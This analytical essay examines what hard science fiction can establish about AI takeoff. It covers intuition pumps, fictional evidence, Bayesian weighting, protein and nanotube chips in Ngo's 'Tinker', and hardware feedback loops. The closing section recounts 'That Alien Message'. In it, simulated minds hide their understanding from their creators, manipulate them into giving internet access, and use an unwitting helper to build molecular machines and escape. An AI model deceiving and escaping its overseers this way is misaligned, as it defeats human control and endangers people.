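# Science fiction as a tool for AI forecasting: what hard stories about superintelligence can and cannot establish

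## Stories, thought experiments and evidence

Science fiction about artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly entertainment, but people who try to forecast the technology use a small part of it as a tool. Some AI researchers write short stories to think through how a machine might become far more capable than people. Researcher Richard Ngo's "Tinker", for example, is about an AI that rebuilds its own hardware. Some forecasters publish scenarios that assign dates to future events and ask readers to criticize them. One such scenario, AI 2027, was published in 2025 and describes AI systems coming to do most of the work of AI research.

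AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, keeps a public collection called *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*. The group includes a work if enough of it is plausible or "correctly evocative", and rates each one roughly by realism, ease of reading and its tendency to evoke some specific useful intuition. Some works are drafts that their writers revise in response to comments, and the group particularly wants criticism of departures from realism.

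The author of a story chooses everything that happens in it, so readers can't learn from a fictional machine's escape how often machines escape from laboratories. Yet careful people say they have learned something from stories like this. What could they have learned?

Hard science fiction tries to keep to known science and engineering and to follow its premises consistently. Its AI stories often concern superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and forecasters call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. In both fiction and forecasting, a fast takeoff usually results from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next.

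### Intuition pumps

Philosophers have long used short stories in their arguments. Daniel Dennett named these stories "intuition pumps" when he criticized one of them, John Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's story, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the shapes with other shapes, which he passes back. Chinese readers take these for sensible answers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle used the case to argue that a person could carry out a program and still lack the relevant intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. He concluded that nobody could create a mind just by designing programs.

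In a reply the same year, Dennett called Searle's story an "intuition pump", a thought experiment that draws out an intuitive judgment, which may or may not survive a change in the story's details. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay that collects Dennett's remarks on the subject, quotes his original verdict that such a device is typically "a persuader or pedagogical tool" rather than a means of discovery. Dennett complained that the story directs attention to the man and away from the whole system of man, rules and records. Anyone who pictures what that system would need to hold a conversation finds it much less obvious that the system understands nothing. Dennett's collaborator Douglas Hofstadter objected to the phrase "bits of paper", which he thought led readers to underestimate the size of the software by many orders of magnitude. None of this proves that a program can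 understand Chinese, and Dennett claimed only that Searle had failed to prove the opposite.

In Brockman (1996), *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, Dennett admits that he first used the term as a criticism, but he goes on to praise intuition pumps as a class. He counts Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon among them, and says he knows of no philosopher who thinks either is a logically sound argument for anything. "They're not arguments, they're stories", he says, and they have lasted because they structure how people think about a problem. By 2013 he considered some intuition pumps excellent, some dubious and a few deceptive. He recommended testing them by varying the details of the story to see whether the intuition holds, a method that applies directly to science fiction.

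Dennett also wrote, as a rule of thumb, that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. Galileo could imagine away friction and learn something about motion. A philosopher who imagines a cow giving birth to an atom-for-atom copy of a shark, and then asks whether the calf is a shark, learns nothing that a biologist would want to know. By this rule, a hard science fiction story that respects the speed of light and the cost of computer chips ought to be worth more than a story that ignores them. That seems right, but a superintelligence is itself a large departure from anything people have observed, and an author can describe the chips accurately while still guessing about the mind that runs on them.

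### Fictional evidence and fictional insight

The standard case against learning from such stories comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who also writes fiction. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. It defines the fallacy as drawing real-world conclusions from statements invented and selected for writing fiction. Yudkowsky (2007) sets out the argument at length in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had noticed that when he brought up advanced AI, people responded more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

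Part of Yudkowsky's objection is that storytellers and forecasters want different things. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that hardly anyone has seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and with no successor. Such a film would be dull, however probable the event might be. Readers could in principle correct for known distortions of this sort, but Yudkowsky thinks a deeper problem would remain, because stories do not use probability distributions. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A novelist has to choose one weapon and one course of events, and cannot express uncertainty about the rest.

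His next point concerns how a possibility comes to be considered in the first place. Suppose there are 2^100 equally likely ways for the future to go, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. Each bit of evidence halves the field, so 98 bits leave four candidates and two more leave one. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to get down to the last four. Someone who opens a discussion with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped those 98 bits and started arguing about one candidate. The question also leads people to picture a long war between people and robots, and to overlook the possibility that the contest is over in an instant, or that there are many different ways to build a mind.

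Yudkowsky says that people reason about films like *The Terminator* as though the events had happened on another planet, and so treat them as historical cases for comparison. He does not claim that people believe the films, since those who had seen *The Terminator* did not hide in shelters on the date it gave for nuclear war. He caught himself reasoning this way in a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, when somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has advanced technology but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's medical condition.

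In correcting the mistake, he writes that it would have been legitimate to say that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as weakened, for reasons that may or may not reflect Vinge's best forecast, and to give that choice "an appropriate weight of evidence". A story can therefore be evidence about its author. If the author knows a lot about computing and was trying to be accurate, the choices in the story also provide some indirect evidence about computing.

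A little over two years later, in January 2010, Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, replied in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* that readers should look to fiction for insight rather than evidence. He argues that fiction can supply insight even where it supplies almost no evidence, and he credits a single work from 1992 with several insights that had shaped his life. His main example of an insight is a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and that deserves a probability well above zero. Stories can help people in this way because people consider only a small number of hypotheses. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need this help, since it would already have considered every hypothesis and all its consequences.

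One comment under Wei Dai's post shows how a story can both inform and distract. The reader says that the T-1000, the pursuing robot in *Terminator 2*, gave him an early notion of an agent that does whatever reaches its goal, and that this may later have helped him grasp the idea of a non-human optimisation process. He also points out that the plot makes no sense if the T-1000 is such an agent, because it would have killed its target at the first clear line of sight, and the machines could have sent a bomb instead. Wei Dai hoped people could learn roughly this skill of keeping a story's concept while discarding its events.

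Another commenter, less impressed, wrote that in a sane world ideas about the future would come from people asking directly what could happen. He offered as a model the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that pursues making paperclips at the expense of everything else, which was devised to make a point and has no plot to serve. The person he was answering agreed that this would be ideal, but replied that most people would never have encountered certain ideas about the future if they had waited for serious studies. Both seem to be correct. The exchange also suggests a reason forecasters began to write their own stories, since an author who starts from the question of what could happen removes at least some of the distortion that Yudkowsky complained of.

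*Learning from counterfactuals* (Gyrodiot, 2020) gives another benefit of imagined events, which is that our reactions to them later inform real decisions. That is plausible, but it is also a risk, because those reactions may be to something that could never happen.

### Whether a thought experiment is an argument

Philosophers of science have a version of the same dispute about thought experiments, where the examples are clearer. Physicists have reached important results by imagining experiments that nobody performed. If knowledge of the world comes from observing it, how could they have reached those results?

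In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, John Norton argues that pure thought can only transform what people already know, and that argument is the way to do this without losing truth. A thought experiment that yields knowledge must therefore be an argument in picturesque disguise. He takes Einstein's rotating disk as a typical case. Measuring rods lie across a spinning disk and around its rim. Under special relativity, a moving object is shorter along its direction of motion, so the rods on the rim shorten and the rods along the radius do not. More of the shortened rods are needed to go around the rim, so the measured circumference exceeds π times the diameter, and the geometry of the disk is not Euclidean. Norton writes this out as four premises and two conclusions, leaving out only the picture and details that don't affect the result, such as whether the rods are wood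 or brass.

He also proposes a test for any rival theory. Thought experiments come in pairs that support opposite results, and a good theory has to explain what went wrong in the one that fails. One of his pairs concerns a helicopter rotor. A rotor that drives a mass *m* of air downward each second at speed *v* produces a lift of *mv*. Doubling its radius quadruples the area it sweeps, so at the same rate of rotation it would move 4*m* each second. If the rate of rotation is then halved, the air moves at *v*/2 and the mass per second drops to 2*m*, so the lift is 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*, as before. Repeating these steps forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that stands still and still produces lift. But a small rotor at rest produces no lift, and doubling its size forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that stands still and produces none.

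Both stories are easy to follow, but they cannot both be right. On Norton's account, there must be a false premise or a bad step. The likely error here is the assumption that whatever holds at every stage of an endless series also holds at its end. Norton remarks that supporters of almost every scientific theory, "from the profound to the profoundly false", have had little trouble finding thought experiments in their favour. Similarly, a competent author can write about an AI takeoff that lasts a weekend or one that never gets going, and readers cannot tell from the quality of the prose which to believe.

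Tamar Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, disagrees. She holds that reasoning about particular imagined objects can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information could not. Her example is Galileo's refutation of the Aristotelian view that heavier bodies fall faster. On that view, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. The contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed.

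Her claim is stronger than it first looks, because logic alone does not establish Galileo's conclusion. A contradiction shows that some premise is false without showing which. A stubborn Aristotelian could deny, for example, that two stones on a string count as one body with one weight. Hardly anyone who pictures the stones denies this, and Gendler thinks this is because readers take part by asking themselves what they would expect to see. Norton answers that ordinary arguments also overturn concepts. Russell's paradox, a few lines about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, refuted the naive idea that every property defines a set. Norton grants that the way someone tells a thought experiment may steer readers towards one conclusion, but asks why that steering should lead to the truth.

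James Robert Brown goes further than Gendler, holding that the right kind of thought experiment lets people grasp laws of nature directly, much as they see objects. Norton objects that people quickly learn when eyesight is unreliable, whereas nobody knows how to tell a successful perception of a law from a mistaken one. Galileo's own wording slightly supports Norton, since his spokesman promises "a short and conclusive argument" in a passage quoted by Schrenk (2004) in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*.

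The dispute is still open, but both sides lead to much the same practical advice for stories about superintelligence. If imagining a scenario can teach us something that the bare argument cannot, it presumably does so by drawing on what the reader has absorbed without putting it into words. Readers have a lifetime of experience with falling objects but none with minds far beyond the human, so a reader who asks "what would I expect to see?" is likely to be drawing on other stories. It is therefore safer to treat a story about AI as Norton would, as an argument, and write out its premises.

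### What a story does to a probability

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between a story and a check on a story exact. In its simplest form it uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the premise is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the premise is false. The numbers in the example below are invented.

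Suppose a story depends on the technical premise that an AI system could find a much cheaper way to train its successor, and a reader gives this premise a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader then learns that the story exists. If authors would be equally likely to write it whether or not the premise is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds remain 1 to 4 and the reader should still say 20%, however good the story is.

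Then an engineer takes the mechanism out of the story and checks it against known results. Suppose true premises pass this check 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. A pass is then four times as likely if the premise is true. Of 100 such premises, 20 are true and 80 are false. Sixteen of the true ones pass and so do 16 of the false ones, which means that passing raises the probability from 20% to 50%. Failing lowers it to about 6%, because only 4 of the 68 premises that fail are true. The story supplied the mechanism to test, but the change in probability comes from the check.

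Yudkowsky's "appropriate weight" fits into the same formula. If an expert author would write this story in 60% of the worlds where the premise is true and in 50% of those where it is false, the ratio is 1.2, and a prior probability of 20% rises to 23%. This gain is small, and it shrinks towards zero as the author cares more about the plot.

A check on a story's premises is useful only if false premises can fail it. Suppose the only check is whether the mechanism sounds plausible to the reader, and that a good writer can make 90% of true premises and 80% of false ones sound plausible. A premise with a 20% chance of being true would then have a 22% chance after passing. Experiments on how narrative persuades people give further reason to distrust this check.

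Wei Dai's insight applies before any of this arithmetic starts. In practice, a hypothesis that nobody has thought of is like one with a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no amount of evidence can support it until somebody thinks of it. One commenter on Wei Dai's post argued that somebody having thought of a hypothesis is already weak evidence for it in the ordinary sense, because people do not produce hypotheses at random. That may be true, but novelists choose their hypotheses partly for dramatic effect.

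### Four kinds of claim

How much checking a story needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. In one simple plot, a company's AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and within two years the latest version is a superintelligence. People might use this plot to support any of four claims, and they often switch between them without noticing.

The most modest claim is that something can happen, regardless of how likely it is or how soon. One sound mechanism is enough to answer someone who said there was none. But a story's coherence doesn't establish even this claim, since the motionless rotor that produces lift was also coherent, at least on a first reading. Showing that something is possible requires a working example or a derivation from science that people already trust.

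A claim about consequence says that one thing follows from another, such as "if AI systems can redesign themselves in a certain way, then takeoff is fast." Thought experiments are best suited to these claims because the work is mostly deduction. Suppose the first redesign takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, never reaches 24 months however many redesigns there are. But if every redesign also needs three months to manufacture chips, ten redesigns take at least thirty months. Manufacturing is then a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Both results are arithmetically correct, but which one describes the world depends on the essential premises, the ones without which the outcome would not follow, and arithmetic can't establish those premises.

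Claiming that a story's plot is likely requires a probability for each essential premise and an account of the alternatives, but a story follows only one course of events. The plot can be no more probable than its least probable essential premise, and it is usually much less probable. Describing one convincing route to superintelligence doesn't show how many other routes lead to different outcomes.

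Claims about timing need the most evidence. They require a starting date and a rate for every step, and two people who agree that the plot is possible, coherent and probable can still disagree by decades about when it will happen. Writers often supply dates anyway because a scene has to take place at some time, so a date in a story may reflect a careful estimate or just the need for a date. Dates are easier to test than the rest of the plot, because readers can check them once they have passed.

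## "Tinker": an AI that rebuilds its own hardware

In Richard Ngo's short story "Tinker", a near-future AI develops computer chips made from proteins and carbon nanotubes. Proteins are folded chain molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells. A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a cylinder one or two billionths of a metre across. Some nanotubes have electrical properties suited to transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The plot matters for forecasting because an AI that runs on better chips can think faster, which should help it design the next ones.

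The story is one of 22 in Ngo's *The Gentle Romance*, published in December 2025. According to Ngo's announcement, most of the stories are revised versions of ones he had posted online, and they share the theme of struggling to hold on to an identity during radical technological change.

Ngo worked as a research engineer at DeepMind, spent a year on a philosophy PhD at Cambridge and then became an in-house futurist at OpenAI. In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he said that very few academic communities even try to be precise about the most interesting questions. Hsu said that physicists speculate freely about the multiverse but become exacting when someone proposes spending half the budget on a machine to test the idea. Hard science fiction is one way to be precise about a speculative subject, though no funding decision depends on the result.

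In the introduction to *Stories*, a sequence of his fiction on LessWrong, Ngo says he writes fiction because it "forces concreteness", both about the future and about how people or AIs would experience it. A story about AI speeding up engineering needs a particular engineer who is waiting for a particular thing, whereas an essay can make the general claim without one. L Rudolf L, another forum writer who has tried the form, agrees that transformative AI is hard to visualise and finds concrete stories about it lacking, especially positive ones.

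The collection's title story, "The Gentle Romance", is a good example of how concrete detail can show bottlenecks that a smooth growth curve would leave out. A programmer has an AI that writes most of his code, but he still has to scrutinise the code to see how it fits together. Once he learns to read the whole codebase as a pattern of shapes, the slow part of his job is finding out what users want and negotiating with other teams over which features come first. Years later, copies of parts of his mind run on hundreds of processors, and his biological brain has become the slow part. Ngo gives no growth rates, but because he follows one man's working life, he has to decide what would hold the man up next.

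A concrete story can still be wrong. In his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book in which the engineer Eric Drexler popularised building with molecular machines, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky found it curious that the most successful attempts to predict technology came from science fiction writers such as Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Arthur C. Clarke. But Minsky listed only writers people remember for being right. To know whether novelists forecast well, somebody would also have to count novelists' failed predictions.

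### What reviewers report

*The Gentle Romance Book Review*, whose writer received a free early copy, gives the most specific praise for the engineering in "Tinker". It calls the engineering in both "Tinker" and "Succession", a story told from the perspective of a probe that colonises a distant galaxy, realistic and accurate: "there are numbers, they add up correctly". In Recomendo's *Rewarding sci-fi book*, the writer and editor Kevin Kelly says more generally that the collection has "technically plausible scenarios". A reader on the book's Goodreads page describes "Tinker" as a story about using carbon-based biology to take hardware down to the scale of atoms. This reader had long wondered why nanotechnology lagged behind predictions, and suspects that the obstacles include poor simulation, missing knowledge and the limits of biological manufacturing.

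These are useful descriptions but weak evidence. The first reviewer was delighted at how closely Ngo's fiction matched their existing expectations, and so was probably easier to convince than most readers. Ngo also knows more about some of the premises than others. He has worked on machine learning at two leading laboratories, so his choices about how an AI might behave deserve some of the "appropriate weight" that Yudkowsky allowed to informed authors, but his choices about protein chemistry deserve less.

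Any plot in which an AI gains by building chips from proteins and nanotubes depends on several essential premises:

1. Molecular machinery can build or arrange fast electronic parts, and can do it reliably enough for a working chip.
2. An AI can design that machinery without a prohibitive number of failed experiments.
3. The finished chips beat the silicon chips that the AI already has.
4. Better chips lead to better designs quickly enough for the gains to compound.

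Correct arithmetic is a fairly low bar for such a plot. In an example that is not from the story, a single-celled alga about a micron wide weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram. If it doubles once a day, after 60 days there are 2^60 cells, or about 10^18, which together weigh about a tonne. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that every cell gets all the light and nutrients it needs. That stops being true long before day 60, because the cells at the surface shade the ones below. A reviewer who checked only the multiplication would miss this problem. "Tinker" may well do better, but the story's reviewer doesn't list its numbers or say where they came from, and a story like this would go wrong in its inputs.

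### Machines made of protein

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use living cells to argue for the first premise in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Algae are already microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and they can double in number in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it may be hard to believe an AI with a biology laboratory could ever build such factories. Algae also contain ribosomes, the structures in every cell that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to universal 3D printers.

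This refutes the claim that molecular machines are impossible, but it doesn't show that they could make computer chips. Ribosomes join amino acids into chains, but the plot needs biological machinery to make carbon nanotubes and wire them into circuits, which no known organism does. Brains show that biology can compute with very little energy, but a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a transistor in an ordinary processor switches billions of times a second.

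Drexler proposed a way to cross that gap decades ago. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his 1986 book, he describes proteins as lumpy, unusually flexible machines. Their parts are very small clumps of atoms, and many of the bonds between atoms can bend or rotate. Chemists have only limited control over how molecules join, while chip engineers can use light to project a pattern directly onto silicon. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he recalls the path he set out in 1981. People would first learn to design proteins, then use them to build molecular machinery that could place reactive groups of atoms precisely, and then use that machinery to make devices to exact atomic specifications.

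During his PhD in the 1990s, the chemist Christian Schafmeister worked on an artificial protein called 4HB1. It folded well but did nothing else, and in *Molecular Lego* (Scientific American, 2007) he calls it "a molecular doorstop". He was most bothered that success with one protein revealed no simple rules for making the next, and he began to suspect that no such rules existed. He gave up on folding as a way to build custom machinery and turned to rigid blocks that snap together.

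Schafmeister was right to doubt that simple rules would suffice, but machine learning has made much of the problem tractable without them. Arc Institute's *Proto*, a programming language for designing biological molecules, lets a user state what a design should do and then searches for sequences that fit. The institute designed matched pairs of proteins and the stretches of DNA they act on, and obtained working designs after testing only tens of candidates in the laboratory. In April 2026, the DNA nanotechnology researcher Marco Lolaico reported in his newsletter, Plenty of Room, on AI-designed proteins that hold together at 150°C because of extra hydrogen bonds in their load-bearing strands. This matters for electronics, since working chips run hot enough to unfold most natural proteins. In October the newsletter covered protein-cutting enzymes that researchers had designed from scratch.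 Drexler thinks AI has removed the obstacle, a view he states in his title.

Some proteins can already do simple computation. *Frontiers of Materials That Learn* (2026), the National Academies' proceedings of an October 2025 workshop, includes the researcher Possu Huang's description of a neural network made of proteins. The network compares the amounts of several inputs and produces a "winner takes all" output. SciTechDaily describes logic circuits that assemble themselves from proteins. Their designers, among them the chemist Ryan Chiechi, wanted to exploit tunnelling, in which an electron crosses a gap that it would lack the energy to cross under classical physics. In ordinary wires a nanometre apart, tunnelling is a nuisance because it lets current leak from one to the other. Neither the protein network nor the circuits come close to competing with a commercial processor.

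Nanotubes are closer to conventional electronics. In 2006 Salon listed nanotubes linked to DNA among the rudimentary products of a field that mixes biology with engineering. In 2019 Max Shulaker's group at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, and it ran a short program. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, announced in 2024, has 208 billion silicon transistors, about fifteen million times as many. One difficulty is that roughly a third of nanotubes, as normally grown, behave like metals and can't switch off. Another is positioning them precisely, which DNA has helped with. In 2020 Wei Sun and colleagues used trenches made of DNA to lay nanotubes side by side about ten nanometres apart. A companion study made transistors from tubes arranged with DNA, but the transistors performed well only after the DNA and metal ions were rinsed away.

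That experiment is the nearest real counterpart to the materials in "Tinker", and a rough estimate shows that making the parts would be easy but assembling them accurately would be hard. Suppose a chip needs 100 billion proteins, one for each transistor, and each protein is a chain of 300 amino acids. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second, so it takes 15 seconds to make one protein. A bacterium with 20,000 ribosomes would need more than two years to make them all. But a millilitre of dense culture holds around a billion bacteria, which have more than enough ribosomes to make all the proteins at once, in 15 seconds. If the proteins then put one transistor in a million in the wrong place, the chip would have 100,000 faults. The premise that needs checking is therefore accurate assembly on a huge scale, and a story could easily pass over it while getting every fact about ribosomes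 right.

### The dispute over molecular assemblers

In the early 2000s, Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued bitterly in public about whether machines can put atoms where an engineer wants them. Drexler had proposed assemblers, molecular devices that would build products by bringing reactive molecules together in chosen positions. Smalley, his main opponent, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, the family of carbon molecules that includes nanotubes. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would have to control many atoms around each reaction at once, and there wouldn't be room for all the "fingers" this required. He added that the atoms would stick to the fingers and could not be released.

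Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without them, he argued, so guided assembly can work. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that water-based chemistry can't produce most of the materials engineers care about, such as crystals of silicon. Drexler replied that biology was only a precedent. His factories would use rigid machinery to hold molecules and press them together without water. Smalley thought this ignored how subtle chemical reactions are, and neither man persuaded the other.

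Smalley's argument is weaker against a chip made of proteins and nanotubes than against a dry factory that builds nearly anything. Proteins could arrange ready-made nanotubes in water, as the DNA trenches did. But his objection would apply in full if the proteins had to build the nanotubes atom by atom. Its force against "Tinker" therefore depends on where the nanotubes come from.

The US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's technical case in *A Matter of Size* (2006). According to the encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler*, the reviewers concluded that no existing theoretical analysis could settle several questions about how well such systems would perform. They also couldn't predict the best way to build them, and recommended funding experiments. Drexler regards those recommendations as favourable. They were more favourable than Smalley's assessment, but the committee recommended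 experiments because theory couldn't settle the matter, which is not an endorsement of Drexler's conclusion. Researchers have since built a good deal at this scale by other methods. The physicist Paul McEuen describes devices that sense and alter the nanoscale world, some patterned with chip-making techniques and some borrowed from biology.

The argument later moved to forums about AI risk, where Yudkowsky had used "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic self-copying machines made from diamond-like material, as an example of what a superintelligence might build. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cited the phrase as an example of future technology that feels unreal but may still happen, and the critic Émile Torres called it "patently ridiculous". In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the research and found theoretical studies and some early experiments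 in moving single atoms, but nothing close to a working machine. He doubted that even a very capable AI could close the gap quickly, because it would first have to do a great deal of experimental work.

One reply to titotal's argument is that molecular machines don't have to be made of diamond. An AI could start with proteins, which already work as molecular machines, as the AI in "Tinker" does. So titotal's investigation is strong evidence against the diamond design but much weaker evidence against the design in the story.

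Another reply is that a superintelligence could replace most of the experiments with simulation, but large structures are hard to simulate accurately. Chemists often use density functional theory, a method for calculating how electrons hold a structure together. In its ordinary form, the computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so a structure ten times as large takes a thousand times as long. The common versions also handle van der Waals forces badly. These are the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, and they matter a lot when one tiny part has to slide past another. More accurate methods generally take even longer. However, a designer doesn't need to predict how every possible molecule behaves. Drexler argued in 1981 that a protein engineer can choose the sequences that are easiest to predict and ignore the rest. The success of AI protein design suggests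 that he was right, but even Arc Institute's designers needed tens of tries in the laboratory.

### How fast the loop could run

The model below illustrates how quickly an AI would improve by redesigning its own hardware if all of this worked. It extends the earlier example of an AI that keeps redesigning itself and does not come from "Tinker".

The first generation of hardware takes 12 months of thinking to design and another 3 months to make and test. Each new generation doubles the AI's speed, so each design takes half as long as the one before, but making and testing the chips always takes 3 months. The first five generations take 15, 9, 6, 4.5 and 3.75 months, or 38.25 months in all, and no later generation can take less than 3 months.

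This assumes that every design is equally hard, which is generous, because engineers usually find the easy improvements first. If each design is twice as hard as the last, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed. Thinking takes 12 months every time and the cycle stays at 15 months for good. More generally, let *s* be the factor by which speed grows in each generation and *d* the factor by which difficulty grows. Then generation *n* takes

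12 × (*d*/*s*)^(*n*−1) + 3 months.

Thinking time shrinks if *d* is smaller than *s*, stays the same if they are equal, and grows if *d* is larger. The table uses *s* = 2.

| Assumptions | First five generations | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| No physical step | 23.25 months | The infinite series ends at 24 months |
| Physical step fixed at 3 months | 38.25 months | Each generation takes just over 3 months |
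| Physical step starts at 3 months and shrinks by 10% each time | 35.5 months | The infinite series ends at 54 months |
| Physical step fixed, each design 1.5 times as hard | 51.6 months | Each generation approaches 3 months |
| Physical step fixed, each design twice as hard | 75 months | Each generation takes 15 months |

If each improvement requires a physical step that takes a fixed amount of time, the AI can't make infinitely many improvements in a finite time, which physics would rule out anyway, but a fast takeoff is still possible. At one doubling every 3 months, the AI becomes 16 times faster each year. Having to build the chips is a real bottleneck, but it isn't a strong objection to a fast takeoff without an estimate of how long the building takes.

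The AI could also use its old chips to start on the next design during fabrication. The five generations would then take 15, 7.5, 4.5, 3 and 3 months, a total of 33. From the fourth generation on, the next design is ready by the time the current chips arrive, so each generation takes only as long as fabrication. This only works if the AI can design the next chip without seeing how the current one performs, which seems doubtful for an unfamiliar technology made of proteins.

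The length of the physical step is roughly the number of rounds of testing multiplied by the time each round takes. Three months might consist of six two-week rounds. Better design reduces the number of rounds, and tools like Proto are evidence that this is happening, but a design that needs testing still needs at least one round. Automation can reduce the time per round. In June 2026 Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* described a Ginkgo Bioworks laboratory where one-armed robots work on separate projects and a track carries equipment between them. Robots like these can work through the night, but they can't make cells grow faster.

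Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests, but think the delay "probably would not be much hindrance to a superintelligence". In the model's terms, they expect the AI to need few rounds, each of them short. That may be right for proteins, since bacteria can produce a new one within days, but it is less clear for a whole chip. A modern silicon wafer spends about three months in the factory, mostly on hundreds of steps that have to happen in order.

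Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, sort these delays into three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI can write better AI software, which runs on existing chips, so the physical step is short, though training a new system still takes time. It can improve chip technology so that existing factories make better chips, but the new designs and equipment take months or longer. And AI and robots can expand chip production by building more factories, along with the machines and power stations those factories need, but a new chip factory usually takes years.

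The second condition in the model, how fast difficulty grows, is closely related to a quantity in Forethought's work on software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) ask how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total past research effort doubles. If the answer is more than one, progress can speed up when AI does its own research, even with a fixed supply of chips. If it is less than one, progress slows down. The case in the table where each design is twice as hard as the last corresponds to exactly one. A small change in this number can therefore make the difference between a takeoff and a plateau, and nobody has measured it for chips made of protein.

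"Tinker", as its reviewers describe it, is mainly about chip technology. If cells or proteins also did the manufacturing, the loop through chip production might go from being the slowest to one of the faster ones, because a tank of bacteria can multiply in hours. This is probably the most interesting idea that forecasters could take from the story, and they would miss it if they assumed that factories would always look like today's.

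Forethought's scheme also reveals a problem with the plot. An AI that can design working chips from protein would presumably be good at improving software too, and software has the shortest delays. It might become a superintelligence on ordinary silicon before the first protein chip left the laboratory. The chip would then be a product of the takeoff rather than its cause. The new hardware is essential only if software progress first stalls or reaches a limit that only better chips can overcome. That could happen, but it is an additional assumption, and the realism of the chemistry has no bearing on it.

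Of the four kinds of claim, "Tinker" best supports one about consequence, that an AI's progress will accelerate if it can design, build and test much better hardware in short cycles and the work doesn't get harder as fast as the AI improves. It partly supports a claim of possibility, because proteins that compute, nanotube processors and DNA that lines up nanotubes all exist, though nobody has combined them into a chip that outperforms silicon. The reviewers' accounts provide no evidence about how likely such a chip is or when it might arrive. Experiments on assembly errors would provide more evidence about both. If proteins could place a million nanotube transistors with only a handful of faults, the story's chips would deserve a much higher probability than they do now.

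## "That Alien Message": how much a mind could infer from little data

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need few experiments because he thinks a capable enough mind would learn far more from each observation than people do. He argued this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy start to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Somebody has timed the changes so that this regular spacing appears only from Earth. Written as ones and zeros, the changes form groups of 32 bits, with 512 groups to a row. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when the signal has 256 rows and totals half a megabyte.

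After years of analysis, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change step by step according to fixed rules. The scientists distrust complicated formulas fitted to the entire grid, so they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the leading automata would produce. The grids are frames of a video, arriving one per decade. The third shows how the objects accelerate, which forces a major revision, and by the fifth the scientists know almost exactly what to expect.

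Millennia later, the frames show creatures with tentacles trying to teach the humans the word "rock". The humans conclude that they live in a simulation and that its makers are not very bright, and they hide how much they understand. They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, solve the alien equivalent of protein folding, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The contents assemble themselves into molecular machines, and the humans escape the simulation. Three alien days, or half a billion human years, pass between the first conversation and the escape.

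That makes the humans about 60 billion times faster than the aliens who made them. The decade between grids is about five milliseconds for the aliens, so they are filming at an unremarkable 200 frames per second.

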